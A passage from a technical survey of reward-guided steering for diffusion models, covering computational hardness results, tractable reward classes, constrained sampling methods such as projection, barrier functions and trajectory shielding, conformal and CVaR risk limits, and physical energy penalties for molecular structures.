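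The exact guidance term ∇Vₜ must be hard to compute for these models, because otherwise ordinary denoising with it would produce steered samples quickly. Gupta and colleagues also conclude that, for particle methods, a polynomial number of particles is not enough in general. Better intermediate rewards cannot change this if they are fast to compute.

### The exponential bound and the Exponential Time Hypothesis

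Rejection sampling solves the same task slowly. For typical measurements, Gupta and colleagues bound its running time by (C/β)ᵐ times a polynomial in d, where C is a constant. The running time is exponential only in the number of measurements, so sampling with one or two measurements and moderate noise takes little compute.

Proving that no algorithm can do much better than rejection sampling in general requires a stronger assumption, that some one-way function on m bits takes time 2^(cm) to invert, for a constant c > 0. Steering then also takes time exponential in m, and particle methods need exponentially many particles. At the noise level used in the proof, the exponents in this lower bound and in the running time of rejection sampling differ only by a factor of about log log d.

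Since October 2026, fewer functions can satisfy the stronger assumption. That month OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which concerns a problem called 3-SAT: can n true-or-false variables satisfy a list of conditions that each involve three of them? ETH held that this takes time 2^(cn) for some c > 0. Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that OpenAI's algorithm needs, apart from a polynomial factor, only

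2^(C n log log n / √(log n)),

whose exponent grows more slowly than n. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives another subexponential algorithm, whose core an internal Claude model found without human input.

Inverting a function f reduces to solving a 3-SAT problem. The problem has a variable for each logic gate in the circuit that computes f, and its conditions make every gate work correctly and fix the output to the given value. If the circuit for an m-bit function has at most a constant times m gates, the number of variables is proportional to m. The new algorithms then invert f in subexponential time, so f cannot satisfy the stronger assumption. With OpenAI's running time, the same holds for slightly larger circuits, as long as the number of gates grows more slowly than m√(log m)/log log m. But if the circuit has m² gates, the 3-SAT problem has so many variables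 that trying all 2ᵐ inputs is faster than using the new algorithms. The stronger assumption could still hold for such functions, and the exponential bound would then follow as before.

The refutation also limits the scope of a remark by Gupta and colleagues that their hard models need not use deep networks. They point out that many candidate one-way functions have constant-depth circuits in which each output bit depends on a fixed number of input bits. The size of such circuits is linear in the number of output bits, so they can still support the basic theorem but no longer the exponential one.

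The basic theorem does not depend on ETH, because it only needs inversion to take more than polynomial time. A time such as 2^(m^0.9) is subexponential but still far more than polynomial. The refutation also does not speed up steering in practice. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculates that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses.

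### Linear rewards

Moitra and colleagues approached the question from the other side in their February 2026 paper, starting with the simplest rewards. A linear reward, r(x) = b·x, could be the average brightness of an image or the position of a robot arm along one axis. With v = λb, the score of the noised tilted distribution is

∇log qₜ(x) = v/aₜ + ∇log pₜ(x + σₜ²v/aₜ).

So exact steering takes one score evaluation per step, as in unsteered sampling, but at a shifted point. It needs no backward pass.

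The formula comes from completing a square. The density pₜ is a sum of Gaussian bumps, one for each clean sample x₀, and tilting multiplies each bump by exp(v·x₀). The product of a Gaussian and an exponential is another Gaussian of the same width. In this case the result is the original bump evaluated at x + σₜ²v/aₜ, times exp(v·x/aₜ) and a constant that is the same for every x₀. Adding the bumps gives

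qₜ(x) ∝ exp(v·x/aₜ) pₜ(x + σₜ²v/aₜ),

and taking the gradient of the log gives the formula.

For a linear reward, plug-in guidance is a first-order approximation to the exact guidance. The exact guidance is v/aₜ plus the change in the score between x and the shifted point. Plug-in guidance, which differentiates the reward at the clean estimate, instead extrapolates that change from the score's slope at x. The two agree when the score is a straight line, as it is for a normal distribution. In the earlier example with modes at −2 and 2, with r(x) = x, λ = 1, xₜ = 0 and aₜ = 0.5, the exact guidance is 1.36 and the plug-in value is 2.25.

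Moitra and colleagues proved that the method samples the tilted distribution to any desired accuracy in polynomial time if the data are bounded and the score is exact. The bound on the running time does not grow with λ. They warn that a learned score is harder to handle, for the same reason that Cao and colleagues could not extend their own proof to learned scores.

Score errors could seriously distort the guidance computed from this formula. For a standard normal model at aₜ = 0.1, the first term adds 10v and the shift in the second term subtracts 9.9v, leaving guidance of 0.1v. A 1% error in the network's output at the shifted point would be about as large as the guidance. For λ|b| = 1, the shifted point also lies about ten standard deviations from typical training inputs.

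### Quadratic rewards that favour extremes

A positive quadratic reward, such as r(x) = (ℓ·x)²/2 for a fixed vector ℓ, grows as samples move away from zero in either direction. Researchers use rewards of this kind to find rare or novel samples. Moitra and colleagues reduce the problem to linear rewards with an identity called the Hubbard–Stratonovich transform:

exp(u²/2) = the average of exp(uz) over standard normal z.

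Setting u = ℓ·x and λ = 1 turns the quadratic tilt into a mixture of linear tilts, one for each z. The sampler picks z, then draws a sample using the linear reward zℓ·x.

The right probability for z is proportional to exp(−z²/2) Z(z), where Z(z) is the average of exp(zℓ·x) over the model's samples. Estimating Z(z) directly could take exponentially many samples, because a few rare ones may dominate the average. For each z on a grid, the algorithm instead moves from 0 to z in small steps and uses linearly tilted samples to estimate the ratio between the values of Z at neighbouring steps.

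Moitra and colleagues show that alternating between drawing x given z and z given x, instead of using the grid, can get stuck in one mode. With two distant modes, a positive z leads to a sample in the right-hand mode, which leads to another positive z.

If the reward adds up such squares in k directions, z has k coordinates and the grid grows exponentially with k, so the method is fast only for small k. With no limit on k, the problem is intractable even for algorithms whose running time can grow polynomially with the size of the coefficients. The proof uses MAX-CUT, the problem of dividing a network's nodes into two groups with as many links as possible between them. If the model assigns nodes to groups by coin flips and the reward counts the links between groups, strong tilting concentrates probability on the best divisions.

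### A reduction from PARTITION

Changing the sign of the reward makes sampling hard even when the reward depends on only one direction, w. The reward r(x) = −(w·x)² is highest where w·x = 0, much like a reward for matching a single precise measurement. Moitra and colleagues proved that no polynomial-time algorithm can sample the tilted distribution for every model and every w unless NP ⊆ BPP, which few researchers expect. NP contains the yes/no problems for which a fast algorithm can check a proposed solution, and BPP contains those that a fast randomised algorithm can solve with high probability.

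The proof uses PARTITION, the problem of deciding whether a list of integers (such as 1, 2, 3, 4) splits into two groups with equal sums.

1. Let the model produce each of the 16 strings of four +1s and −1s with equal probability. A string assigns each integer to one of two groups. The coordinates are independent, so the score has a simple formula at every noise level.
2. Set w = (1, 2, 3, 4). Then w·x is the difference between the sums of the two groups. It is zero for two strings, which both separate {1, 4} from {2, 3}. For the other 14 it is at least 2 in size.
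3. Steer with λ = d + 5 = 9. The two solutions keep a weight of 1 each, and every other string gets at most e^(−36), or about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶.
4. Draw one steered sample, round each coordinate to +1 or −1, and add up the two groups. The sample almost certainly shows an equal split.

The list 1, 2, 3, 8 has no equal split. The sampler still returns a string, but the procedure outputs "no" because the sums differ, and this check ensures that it never outputs "yes" by mistake.

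The argument works for any number of integers. If a solution exists, its mirror image is also a solution, so solutions have a total weight of at least 2. Every other string has a weight of at most e^(−(d+5)), and there are at most 2ᵈ such strings, so their total weight is below 1/100. At least 200/201 of the tilted distribution therefore lies on solutions. Even a sampler with a Wasserstein error of 1/4 would return a solution more than 90% of the time.

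This proof needs very large coefficients. PARTITION is easy for small integers, because an algorithm can tabulate every reachable sum. The hard cases have integers whose size grows exponentially with d. With a hundred integers of 30 digits each, the coefficients in λ(w·x)² exceed 10⁵⁸, far beyond any realistic reward. The theorem does not rule out an algorithm whose running time grows polynomially with the coefficients, as it does for the positive quadratics method. Moitra and colleagues believe no such algorithm exists but leave the question open.

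Gupta and colleagues' theorem avoids this weakness because its measurement noise is only moderately small, but it needs many measurements and the stronger assumption that one-way functions exist. The ETH refutation does not give a faster algorithm for PARTITION. Fortnow notes on the blog Computational Complexity that it gives nothing new for Subset Sum, of which PARTITION is a special case, because translating Subset Sum into 3-SAT adds too many variables.

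### Convex rewards that depend on a few features

The May 2026 paper by Moitra and colleagues extends the positive result from quadratics to any convex reward that depends on only a few linear features of the sample. Write the reward as r(x) = f(Ax), where A extracts k features and f is convex, which means that its graph never dips below its tangent planes. The algorithm again builds on linear tilts:

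1. Choose a grid of points in the k-dimensional feature space and take the tangent plane to λf at each. The planes lie on or below λf, and the grid is fine enough that the highest plane is always within 1 of it.
2. Add the exponentials of all the planes and multiply by e. The result is never below exp(λf) and exceeds it by at most a factor of eM, where M is the number of planes.
3. Each exponential is a linear tilt. Pick one with probability proportional to its total weight, and draw a sample from it.
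4. Keep the sample with probability exp(λf) divided by the upper bound from step 2. Otherwise return to step 3.

The last step is rejection sampling, but from a distribution already close to the target. If L is the steepest slope of λf and R is the largest possible length of Ax, then M is at most (1 + 4LR)ᵏ. With L = 1 and R = 5, the bound is 21 planes for one feature, 9,261 for three and about 1.7 × 10¹³ for ten. The running time grows only polynomially with d, so an image can have millions of pixels as long as the reward depends on only two or three features. Stronger steering increases L, which makes the method slower.

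Many practical rewards, such as those for hitting a target value or matching a measurement, have a single peak and are typically concave, so this theorem does not cover them.

### Moving samples instead of reweighting them

Concave rewards become tractable if we change the penalty for departing from the model to the squared Wasserstein distance, W²(q, p). This is the average squared distance between samples of q and samples of p when we pair them to make that average as small as possible. Steering then maximises λ r̄(q) − W²(q, p).

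Moitra and colleagues proved that each sample can be treated separately. Draw y from the model in the usual way, and replace it with the point x that maximises

λ r(x) − |x − y|².

For a concave reward this is a standard convex optimisation problem with fast algorithms. No change to the denoising steps is necessary.

Their example is the two-mode model from before, with r(x) = −0.15(x − 2)². At λ = 1/0.15, or about 6.7, the rule maximises −(x − 2)² − (x − y)², which moves each sample y halfway to 2, to x = 1 + y/2. This λ weights reward against squared distance, so it is not comparable with the λ for KL divergence.

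| | Original model | Reweighted (KL, λ = 1) | Moved (Wasserstein, λ = 6.7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of left mode | 50% | 11% | 50% |
| Centre of left mode | −2.00 | −1.49 | 0.00 |
| Standard deviation of each mode | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| Average reward | −1.27 | −0.26 | −0.32 |
| Samples between −0.7 and 0.7 | 3% | 3% | 48% |

Reweighting and moving give similar average rewards but different samples. Reweighting makes left-mode samples rarer, while moving keeps them all but shifts them to the region around 0, which the original model rarely reaches. If the modes were two kinds of image, the moved samples could be implausible blends. Unlike the KL penalty, a Wasserstein penalty allows samples outside the original model's support if they are close enough to it.

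PARTITION shows why this problem is easier. Under strong Wasserstein steering with w = (1, 2, 3, 4), the string (1, 1, 1, 1) moves to about (0.67, 0.33, 0, −0.33). There w·x is zero, which gives a high reward, but the point does not solve the puzzle because it no longer assigns each integer to a group.

Convex quadratic rewards in many dimensions remain intractable with this penalty, again by a reduction from MAX-CUT. If the reward depends on only a few features and has a bounded slope, a grid search over those features works for any shape of reward.

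### Ordinary models and rewards

The hardness theorems show that no fast algorithm works for every model, but a particular image or molecule model could still be easy to steer. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that people use approximate samplers every day and that these "seem to do a decent job". They built their hard model from a one-way function, so they conclude that any theory of why these samplers work must rely on properties of the data.

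Exact steering can be hard only when good samples are rare, because rejection sampling is fast whenever it keeps a reasonable share of the draws. A hard PARTITION problem with 100 integers, for example, may have only two solutions among 2¹⁰⁰ strings. Allowing the samples to have the wrong proportions would not help in such a case, because finding even one good sample is hard.

Moitra and colleagues' February paper lists earlier work on conditions that make steering towards measurements tractable. One algorithm works when the measurement noise is small enough to make the target nearly log-concave (roughly, single-peaked). A single measurement, as in PARTITION, cannot make the target nearly log-concave because it constrains only one direction. Another algorithm requires the model's own distribution to be locally log-concave. A third requires neither condition but guarantees closeness to the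 target only in a weaker sense.

Neural networks that score aesthetics or human preference are neither linear nor, in general, convex functions of a few features, so they fall outside all the tractable classes described here. No one has yet proved that fast exact steering is possible for these rewards, or that it is impossible on the models people use.

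## Enforcing hard constraints and limiting the risk of violations

Exact steering must produce samples that meet the requirement, in the proportions given by the tilted distribution. Some applications don't need the proportions to be right. A robot arm, for example, needs a path that clears the shelf, but it hardly matters how often the planner picks each safe path. Several methods therefore correct each sample until it meets an explicit constraint. Others allow violations but limit how often they happen or how bad they are.

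### Projection

Projection replaces a sample with the nearest point that meets the constraint. Steering with a Wasserstein penalty does the same when the constraint is hard. For the model with modes at −2 and 2 and the constraint x ≥ 0, the tilted distribution keeps only the part above 0, which is almost entirely the right mode. Projecting finished samples instead puts half of them at exactly 0, a value the model rarely produces.

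Projecting during sampling lets the model adapt the rest of the sample. *Enforcing Constraints in Generative Sampling via Adaptive Correction Scheduling* (2026) describes projection after every step as the default and projection at the end as an alternative that needs less computation. The two give different results because the order of projecting and denoising generally matters. However, the constraint describes finished samples, and *Integration Matters* (2026) warns that repeatedly projecting noisy samples can distort the denoising path. *Constraint-Aware Flow Matching* (2026) instead projects the predicted finished sample and redirects the path towards the result.

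Rochman-Sharabi and Louppe (2026), in *Predict-Project-Renoise*, compare three things that a sampler could adjust:

- It can adjust the noisy sample until that sample meets the constraint. Many constraints, such as conservation laws, are meaningless or numerically unstable there.
- It can adjust the clean estimate. The constraint then makes sense, but the adjusted estimate may be unrealistic. In a test on the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, which describes chaotic waves, this produced curves with breaks in them.
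- It can adjust the noisy sample until the clean estimate computed from it meets the constraint. This requires differentiating through the network, but the network's outputs tend to stay realistic.

Their method takes the last option. It then adds fresh noise to the corrected clean estimate to return it to noise level t, and repeats both steps. Rochman-Sharabi and Louppe justify this with an idealised version that draws a clean sample at random from the permitted ones that could have produced xₜ, then adds noise to it. They prove that repeating this converges from any starting point to the correctly constrained distribution at that noise level. The random draw is intractable, so the practical method uses a single corrected estimate. This causes a bias that repetition cannot remove and that is small only when one permitted outcome is much more likely than the others.

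The method kept violations low and matched the intended distribution well on a two-dimensional problem, the wave equation, and a weather model with about 10⁸ dimensions. The projection optimiser stops after eight iterations, so a sample counts as feasible if its violation is below a tolerance, which is 4 × 10⁻⁴ for the wave equation.

### Adjusting the strength during sampling

Projection can be slow when finding the nearest permitted point is itself a hard optimisation problem. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Diffusers for Safe Planning and Control*, compare it with two methods that need only a gradient. Write the constraint as E(x) ≤ 0, and let Ē be the average of E over the samples. The primal-dual method alternates between two updates:

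xₜ₋ₕ = xₜ + h [xₜ + 2(∇log pₜ(xₜ) − λ∇E(xₜ))] + √(2h) ξ

λ ← max(0, λ + ηĒ),

where η is a step size. The update for x is ordinary guidance with reward −E. The update for λ raises the strength while the average constraint is violated and lowers it when there is room to spare, so the user specifies a limit instead of a strength.

The augmented Lagrangian method adds a penalty on the squared violation. Its updates match the primal-dual ones, except that it updates λ before using it in the guidance and replaces η with a coefficient that grows at every step, so it reacts faster to persistent violations.

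Both methods constrain an average. In the two-mode example, suppose the average of 0.15(x − 2)² must be at most 0.26. Exact steering meets this limit at λ = 1, where 11% of samples are still in the left mode. To constrain every sample, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues propose limiting the average of max(0, E) to zero. This rules out violations, but λ would have to grow without bound, as for any hard constraint. Their differentiable substitute, E/(1 + e^(−E)), loses the guarantee because it is slightly negative for permitted samples, and these negative values can offset violations in the average.

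The method's updates provably converge to a local optimum as the number of denoising steps goes to infinity, assuming an accurate score. In practice the number of steps is finite, and the energy's gradient, which the method evaluates at the noisy sample, generally differs from the exact guidance.

The tests used models trained on expert trajectories, with obstacles added at sampling time. SafeDiffuser, an earlier method, solves a small optimisation problem at each step to push the trajectory into the safe region. In the larger of two mazes, the results were:

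| Method | Total violation in the plan | Time per denoising step |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 12.400 | 2.2 ms |
| SafeDiffuser | 0 | 221.9 ms |
| Projection | 0 | 8.3 ms |
| Primal-dual | 0.069 | 2.8 ms |
| Augmented Lagrangian | 0.033 | 2.9 ms |

The gradient methods removed more than 99% of the violation at little extra cost, but only projection and SafeDiffuser removed all of it.

### A constraint that tightens as the noise falls

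Pure noise almost never meets a constraint, so enforcing the constraint from the first step requires a large correction. Enforcing it only at the end can spoil a nearly finished sample. *Provably Safe Generative Sampling with Constricting Barrier Functions* (Gadginmath, Allibhoy and Pasqualetti, 2026) starts with a loose constraint and tightens it gradually. It uses a barrier function, a tool from control theory, which is a function B(x) that is at least zero exactly when x is safe.

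1. Draw the starting noise x_T and choose a slack δ_T large enough that B(x_T) + δ_T ≥ 0. The slack then shrinks on a fixed schedule and reaches zero at t = 0.
2. At each step, compute the margin, B(xₜ) + δₜ. The samples with a margin of at least zero form a "tube" that narrows to the safe set.
3. Propose an ordinary denoising step, including its noise.
4. Require the new margin to be at least ρ times the old one, where ρ is a fixed fraction between 0 and 1.
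5. If the proposal falls short, move it by the smallest distance that makes up the shortfall. To first order, this is the shortfall divided by the length of ∇B, in the direction of ∇B.

Suppose the safe set is x ≤ 1, so B(x) = 1 − x. The current state is 1.8, the slack is about to fall from 1.0 to 0.8, and ρ = 0.5. The margin is now 1 − 1.8 + 1.0 = 0.2, so after the step it must be at least 0.1. Denoising alone would take the sample to 1.65, and the noise draw adds 0.10, so the proposal is 1.75. Its margin is 1 − 1.75 + 0.8 = 0.05, which is 0.05 too small, so the sampler moves it to 1.70. The sample is still unsafe, but later steps will tighten the limit. A noise draw of −0.10 would have given a proposal of 1.55, which would have needed no correction.

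To guarantee that a hard constraint holds, the sampler has to apply the correction after drawing the noise. Gaussian noise is unbounded, so no correction fixed in advance could rule out a violation. A physical controller can't measure future disturbances, but a diffusion sampler gets its noise from a random number generator and can use the drawn value to compute the correction.

The proof is by induction. The margin starts nonnegative, and each step leaves at least ρ times the previous margin, so it stays nonnegative. At t = 0 the slack is zero and the margin equals B(x₀), so the finished sample is safe. The argument holds for every sequence of noise draws and does not require the safe set to be convex.

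The code does not exactly implement this proof, because checking the condition is difficult for a general barrier. It instead replaces B with a linear approximation at the current sample. The approximation is exact for the constraint x ≤ 1. For the constraint x² ≤ 1, with B(x) = 1 − x², a correction at x = 2 that should raise B by 1 raises it by only 0.94. Gadginmath and colleagues do not bound how much such errors can accumulate. Evaluating B on the finished sample and discarding any failure would be a safeguard that takes little computation.

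### Three tests of the barrier method

In all three experiments, every finished sample met its constraint.

The Lorenz system is a set of three equations whose chaotic solutions trace a butterfly shape. A diffusion model generated ten seconds of motion as a single sample, and the constraint capped the average squared departure from the equations at 0.001. Unsteered samples had the right shape but did not follow the equations, while the corrected trajectory closely tracked the true solution. Nearly all the correction happened in the first 40% of the run.

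Using an image model trained on bedrooms, the sampler had to reproduce a given window, 50 by 70 pixels, at a fixed place, with a separate barrier for each pixel. Another constraint required the lower third of the picture to be dark. Both projection at every step and the barrier method met this constraint, but projection produced what looked like a strip of black tape, while the barrier method produced dark furniture.

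In Push-T, a robot pushes a T-shaped block into position. The constraint limited the average squared change in direction and speed between waypoints. Over 100 episodes, the unsteered model broke the limit an average of 14 times per episode, and the corrected model never did. Both earned an average reward of 0.92. Correction increased the time to generate a plan from 47 to 63 milliseconds.

Gadginmath and colleagues measured sample quality only for the window task. They compared 500 corrected images with 500 unsteered ones, masking out the window. The Vendi score, which estimates the effective number of distinct images, fell from 7.35 to about 6.6. FID was about 47, but this is hard to interpret because two sets this small from the same model would also have an FID well above zero, and the paper does not report that baseline. KID, a related distance that corrects for small samples, was 0.010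 ± 0.002, so the surroundings did change. Some change is appropriate because the rest of the room should match the window.

The 100% rate was measured in experiments and doesn't follow from the theorem. With the settings reported for the Lorenz test, the margin starts at 0.1 or more, and the condition in step 4 keeps it above about 0.06 for the whole run. But B can't exceed 0.001 with these settings, so the exact condition must have failed at some step, even though the finished samples passed.

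A second theorem states a bound on the KL divergence from the original model, but its proof does not establish the bound. A correction of length d adds d²/(2v) to the bound if the step's noise has variance v, so the same correction adds less when noise is high. The proof treats a corrected step as a Gaussian with a shifted mean, which would be right only if the sampler chose the correction before drawing the noise. In the worked example, the sampler moves every proposal above 1.70 to exactly 1.70, an outcome with zero probability in an unsteered step, so the divergence between whole runs is infinite.

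The method also failed in two preliminary tests. Learned classifiers were unreliable barriers because they sometimes gave unsafe images a high safety score, which left the correction off. With Stable Diffusion, which denoises a compressed representation and then decodes it, the window came out blurred and off-colour. Gadginmath and colleagues attribute this to the decoder not being invertible, but that can't be the full explanation, because a compressed sample that met the barrier condition would by definition decode to an image that meets the constraint. The sampler must have failed to enforce the condition, perhaps because the straight-line approximation is poor for a decoder.

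### Shielding robot trajectories

Keeping a vehicle safe until the end of its planned trajectory may not be enough, because a truck can be clear of every obstacle at that point and still be going too fast to stop. In *Safe Model Predictive Diffusion with Shielding*, Kim, Majd and colleagues (2025) check each planned action against a backup manoeuvre, such as braking to a standstill.

The planner uses the vehicle's equations of motion and the cost of each trajectory instead of a trained network. At each of 100 denoising steps, it estimates the score directly by drawing 20,000 candidate control sequences around the current one, simulating them, and averaging them with weights proportional to exp(−cost/temperature).

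The shield processes every candidate, one action at a time:

1. Simulate the next state under the planned action.
2. From that state, simulate the backup manoeuvre.
3. If the vehicle stays safe throughout and ends in a state where it can remain safe indefinitely, accept the action and go on to the next.
4. Otherwise, switch to the backup manoeuvre for the rest of the trajectory.

The vehicle starts in a state from which the backup works, and every accepted action leads to another such state, so by induction the vehicle always has a safe way out. An average of safe trajectories can be unsafe, for example when one passes an obstacle on the left and another passes it on the right, so the planner also applies the shield to the final trajectory.

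Kim, Majd and colleagues ran 100 simulated parking trials for each vehicle, with 36 obstacles. The trailer must avoid jackknifing as well as collisions. In the harder version, the planner controls acceleration instead of speed, so the vehicle can't stop instantly.

| Method | Trailer: violations | Trailer: success | Harder trailer: violations | Harder trailer: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty in the cost | 36% | 64% | 19% | 81% |
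| Gradient guidance | 43% | 51% | 20% | 80% |
| Shielding | 0% | 100% | 0% | 98% |

Shielding took 0.6 seconds per plan for the ordinary trailer and 1.6 seconds for the harder one, where the backup takes longer to stop the vehicle. Projection took 33 minutes for a simple vehicle without a trailer and with only six obstacles, and it exceeded the one-hour limit with either trailer.

### From a safe plan to a safe robot

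All these checks apply to a plan. In a second set of experiments, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues also had simulated robots carry out the plans. Hopper is a one-legged robot and Swimmer a jointed one, and the constraint limited the speed of one joint. The table shows the total violation in the plans and during execution.

| Method | Hopper: planned | Hopper: executed | Swimmer: planned | Swimmer: executed |
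|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 2.55 | 2.61 | 8.38 | 1.12 |
| SafeDiffuser | 0 | 0.28 | 0 | 0.65 |
| Projection | 0 | 0.29 | 0 | 0.61 |
| Primal-dual | 0.10 | 0.43 | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| Augmented Lagrangian | 0.08 | 0.38 | 0.08 | 0.00 |

Plans with no violations still led to violations when carried out, and on Swimmer they did worse than plans with small violations. The diffusion model plans a sequence of states, and a separate network, trained on expert motion, works out the action that should lead from each state to the next. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues suggest that the gradient methods' plans stay closer to expert motion, so the network can follow them more accurately.

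These plans already included a barrier condition in physical time. It limits how much of the remaining safety margin the robot may use between consecutive planned states, so the robot slows its approach to the limit. (The barrier of Gadginmath and colleagues tightens over denoising steps instead.) Without the physical-time condition, the augmented Lagrangian method's violation during execution rose from 0.38 to 0.61 on Hopper and from 0.00 to 0.42 on Swimmer.

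None of these guarantees covers a hazard that the constraint omits. The Push-T constraint, for example, limits jerky motion but not collisions, so a smooth path into an obstacle satisfies it.

The shield's proof also holds only if the simulated vehicle behaves like the real one. If a loaded trailer needs twice the simulated braking distance, the backup can pass its check and still end in a crash. Nothing can go wrong between time steps either, which are a quarter of a second apart. At 2 metres per second, the vehicle travels half a metre between checks. Kim, Majd and colleagues left tests on physical vehicles to future work.

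Errors in sensor readings become errors in the constraint. If a sensor places an obstacle 30 centimetres too far away, a plan that clears the reported position by 20 centimetres will hit the obstacle. Even correct readings may not be enough when the surroundings move. In another test by Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, a ball had to avoid a second, moving ball, given only the second ball's current state. The augmented Lagrangian method cut the violation rate from 37.7% to 1.6%, while projection cut it only to 25.8%.

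### Conformal calibration

Conformal prediction measures a model's errors and leaves room for them, without assumptions about the model's inner workings. Suppose a model predicts a safety score that must stay below 0.10, and its predictions are compared with the true scores in 99 past cases that it was not trained on. If the 95th smallest error is 0.03, the true score of a new case will lie within 0.03 of its prediction with a probability of at least 95%. A controller can allow for this error by accepting only predictions below 0.07.

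The 95% is an average over possible calibration sets and new cases, so it isn't guaranteed in each kind of situation. It also requires the new case to resemble the calibration cases. A controller breaks that condition when it searches for unusually good actions, because these may be the ones the model gets wrong.

*From Uncertain to Safe* (Hu, Qian and colleagues, 2025) adapts the idea to physical systems such as fluids, where a diffusion model generates a control sequence together with the predicted response. The method gives more weight to calibration examples that the steered model is more likely to produce, to account for the difference between old data and new controls. It adds the resulting error margin Q to the predicted safety score and uses the sum both in the guidance and to fine-tune the network before and during use, so it combines steering with further training.

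The coverage theorem requires independent calibration examples and correct weights, and the data must cover whatever the steered model might produce. However, the algorithm only approximates the weights, and it uses Q to retrain the model whose errors Q measures, so the calibration set is no longer independent of the model. The main formula also multiplies each error by its normalised weight, which would divide the margin by the number of examples if the weights were equal. The standard method instead uses the weights to decide how much each example counts towards the quantile, as does a later theorem in the paper.

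The experiments are more encouraging. In the fluid task, the controller had to steer smoke to an exit while letting at most 10% of it enter a danger zone, although 53% of the training examples broke that limit. Hu and colleagues' method had no unsafe runs and delivered 35% of the smoke. TREBI, another diffusion planner, delivered 70% but was unsafe in 18% of runs. Removing the margin Q from Hu and colleagues' method raised delivery to 64% but made 12% of runs unsafe.

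Hu and colleagues also simulated a tokamak, a device that confines fusion plasma with magnetic fields. The task was to follow target values for two properties of the plasma while keeping a measure of its stability above 4.98. Both their method and TREBI stayed above this limit in every test, with tracking errors of 0.0094 and 0.0261 respectively. The unsafe rates in all the experiments are multiples of 2%, which suggests 50 test cases per task. Zero failures in 50 cases is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 6%.

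### Limits on probability and on the worst tail

A chance constraint sets the permitted failure rate directly. For example, a power-plant schedule might be acceptable if it meets demand with a probability of at least 95%. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learn Feasibility Once, Optimize All Objectives*, train a diffusion model only on decisions that passed such a test in simulated scenarios. They then steer it towards low cost by resampling particles. Steering cannot produce decisions outside the model's support, so if every decision the model can generate is acceptable, every steered decision is too.

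Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a trained model may not meet this ideal condition, and steering can magnify a small failure. Suppose 1% of the model's decisions are unacceptable but have a λr value 3 higher than the rest. Tilting multiplies their odds by e³, or about 20, which raises their share to 17%.

A failure rate also doesn't measure how bad the failures are. Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) at level β is the average cost in the worst fraction 1 − β of cases. If seven of ten equally likely outcomes have cost 0 and the other three have costs 1, 4 and 10, the average cost is 1.5, but CVaR at level 0.8 is 7, the average of the worst two.

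Liang and Yu use it to steer diffusion models. They minimise a mixture of average cost and CVaR, with weight m on CVaR, plus the usual KL penalty. CVaR equals the smallest value, over all thresholds c, of

c + (average of max(0, E − c)) / (1 − β).

For a fixed c, the problem becomes ordinary steering with the energy

(1 − m) E + m [c + max(0, E − c)/(1 − β)],

so existing samplers can handle it. With m = 1 and β = 0.8, costs below the threshold make no difference and each unit above it counts five times. Only c remains to be found, which takes a one-dimensional search over samples from the original model. The search objective can have several local minima, so Liang and Yu add a quadratic term and settle for a slightly different target.

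Their main theorem bounds the total variation distance between the sampler's output and this target. Total variation is the largest difference in probability that the two distributions give to any event. If costs span a range R and the sampler takes N steps, the distance is, with high probability, at most

½ λ √N exp(λR[1 − m + m/(1 − β)]) ε + mλ ε_c / (4(1 − β)),

where ε is the error in the learned estimate of future cost and ε_c is the error in the threshold. The theorem assumes bounded costs, exact sampling of every tilted step, and a future-cost function that a simple linear model can represent. The bound is also loose. With λ = R = m = 1, β = 0.8 and 50 steps, the first term is about 525ε, so an error of 0.002 already pushes the bound above 1, where it is empty. And a sampler that matches its target perfectly only achieves the best trade-off, which does not keep CVaR below any chosen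 limit.

In a two-dimensional test with frequent extreme values, Liang and Yu compared their objective with ordinary steering, using soft value-based decoding for both.

| | Average cost | CVaR at level 0.8 | Share above the original model's 80th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.37 | 8.38 | 19.4% |
| Ordinary steering | 0.71 | 1.34 | 1.95% |
| CVaR steering | 0.59 | 1.02 | none observed |

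Both steered samplers used λ = 1, but the CVaR energy gives costs above the threshold five times the weight, so it steers more strongly. That may explain why even the average cost fell. CVaR steering kept its advantage in the tail at all four strengths Liang and Yu tried, and it also offered a better trade-off between tail costs and likelihood under the original model.

When Stable Diffusion was given the prompt "cat" and the reward was how well an image file compresses, the average reward of the worst 20% of images improved from −89.7 with ordinary steering to −78.4. When the reward was an aesthetic score, this average barely changed, from 5.52 to 5.53, compared with 5.46 for the unsteered model.

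## Physical energies for molecules and proteins

A molecule has to satisfy many geometric constraints, and chemists know the permitted range for most of them, so the energy can be an explicit formula instead of a learned score. Much recent work steers cofolding models such as AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-2, which predict how a protein and other molecules fit together. The user supplies the protein's amino-acid sequence and the chemical structure of any ligand (a small molecule, such as a drug, that binds to the protein). The model then generates coordinates for every atom by diffusion.

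Cofolding models often get the overall shape right but the local chemistry wrong. Qurat-ul-ain, Teh and colleagues (2026) explain in *Inference-Time Projection for Physically Valid Biomolecular Diffusion Models* that many earlier models represented proteins in ways that fixed much of the local geometry in advance. Cofolding models instead place atoms freely and learn realistic bonds mostly from examples, so nothing stops two atoms from overlapping.

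### Bonds, clashes and handedness as penalties

Most of the energy terms have a flat bottom: they are zero inside a permitted range and grow outside it. For a quantity d that should lie between d_min and d_max, Gastegger, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *BioEmu2*, give the penalty

h(d) = max(d_min − d, 0) + max(d − d_max, 0).

A single bond between two carbon atoms is about 1.52 Å long (an ångström, Å, is a ten-billionth of a metre). *AtomSteer* (Cai, Jäger and colleagues, 2026) allows ligand bonds a tolerance of 12.5%, which gives a range of 1.33 to 1.71 Å. A bond of 1.60 Å has no penalty, and a bond of 1.80 Å has a penalty of 0.09. A gradient step of size 0.02 would move each atom of the longer bond 0.02 Å towards the other, shortening the bond to 1.76 Å.

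The other requirements take similar forms:

- **Bond angles** become distances. Two bonds of 1.52 Å that meet at 109.5° put their outer atoms 2.48 Å apart, so a range for that distance limits the angle.
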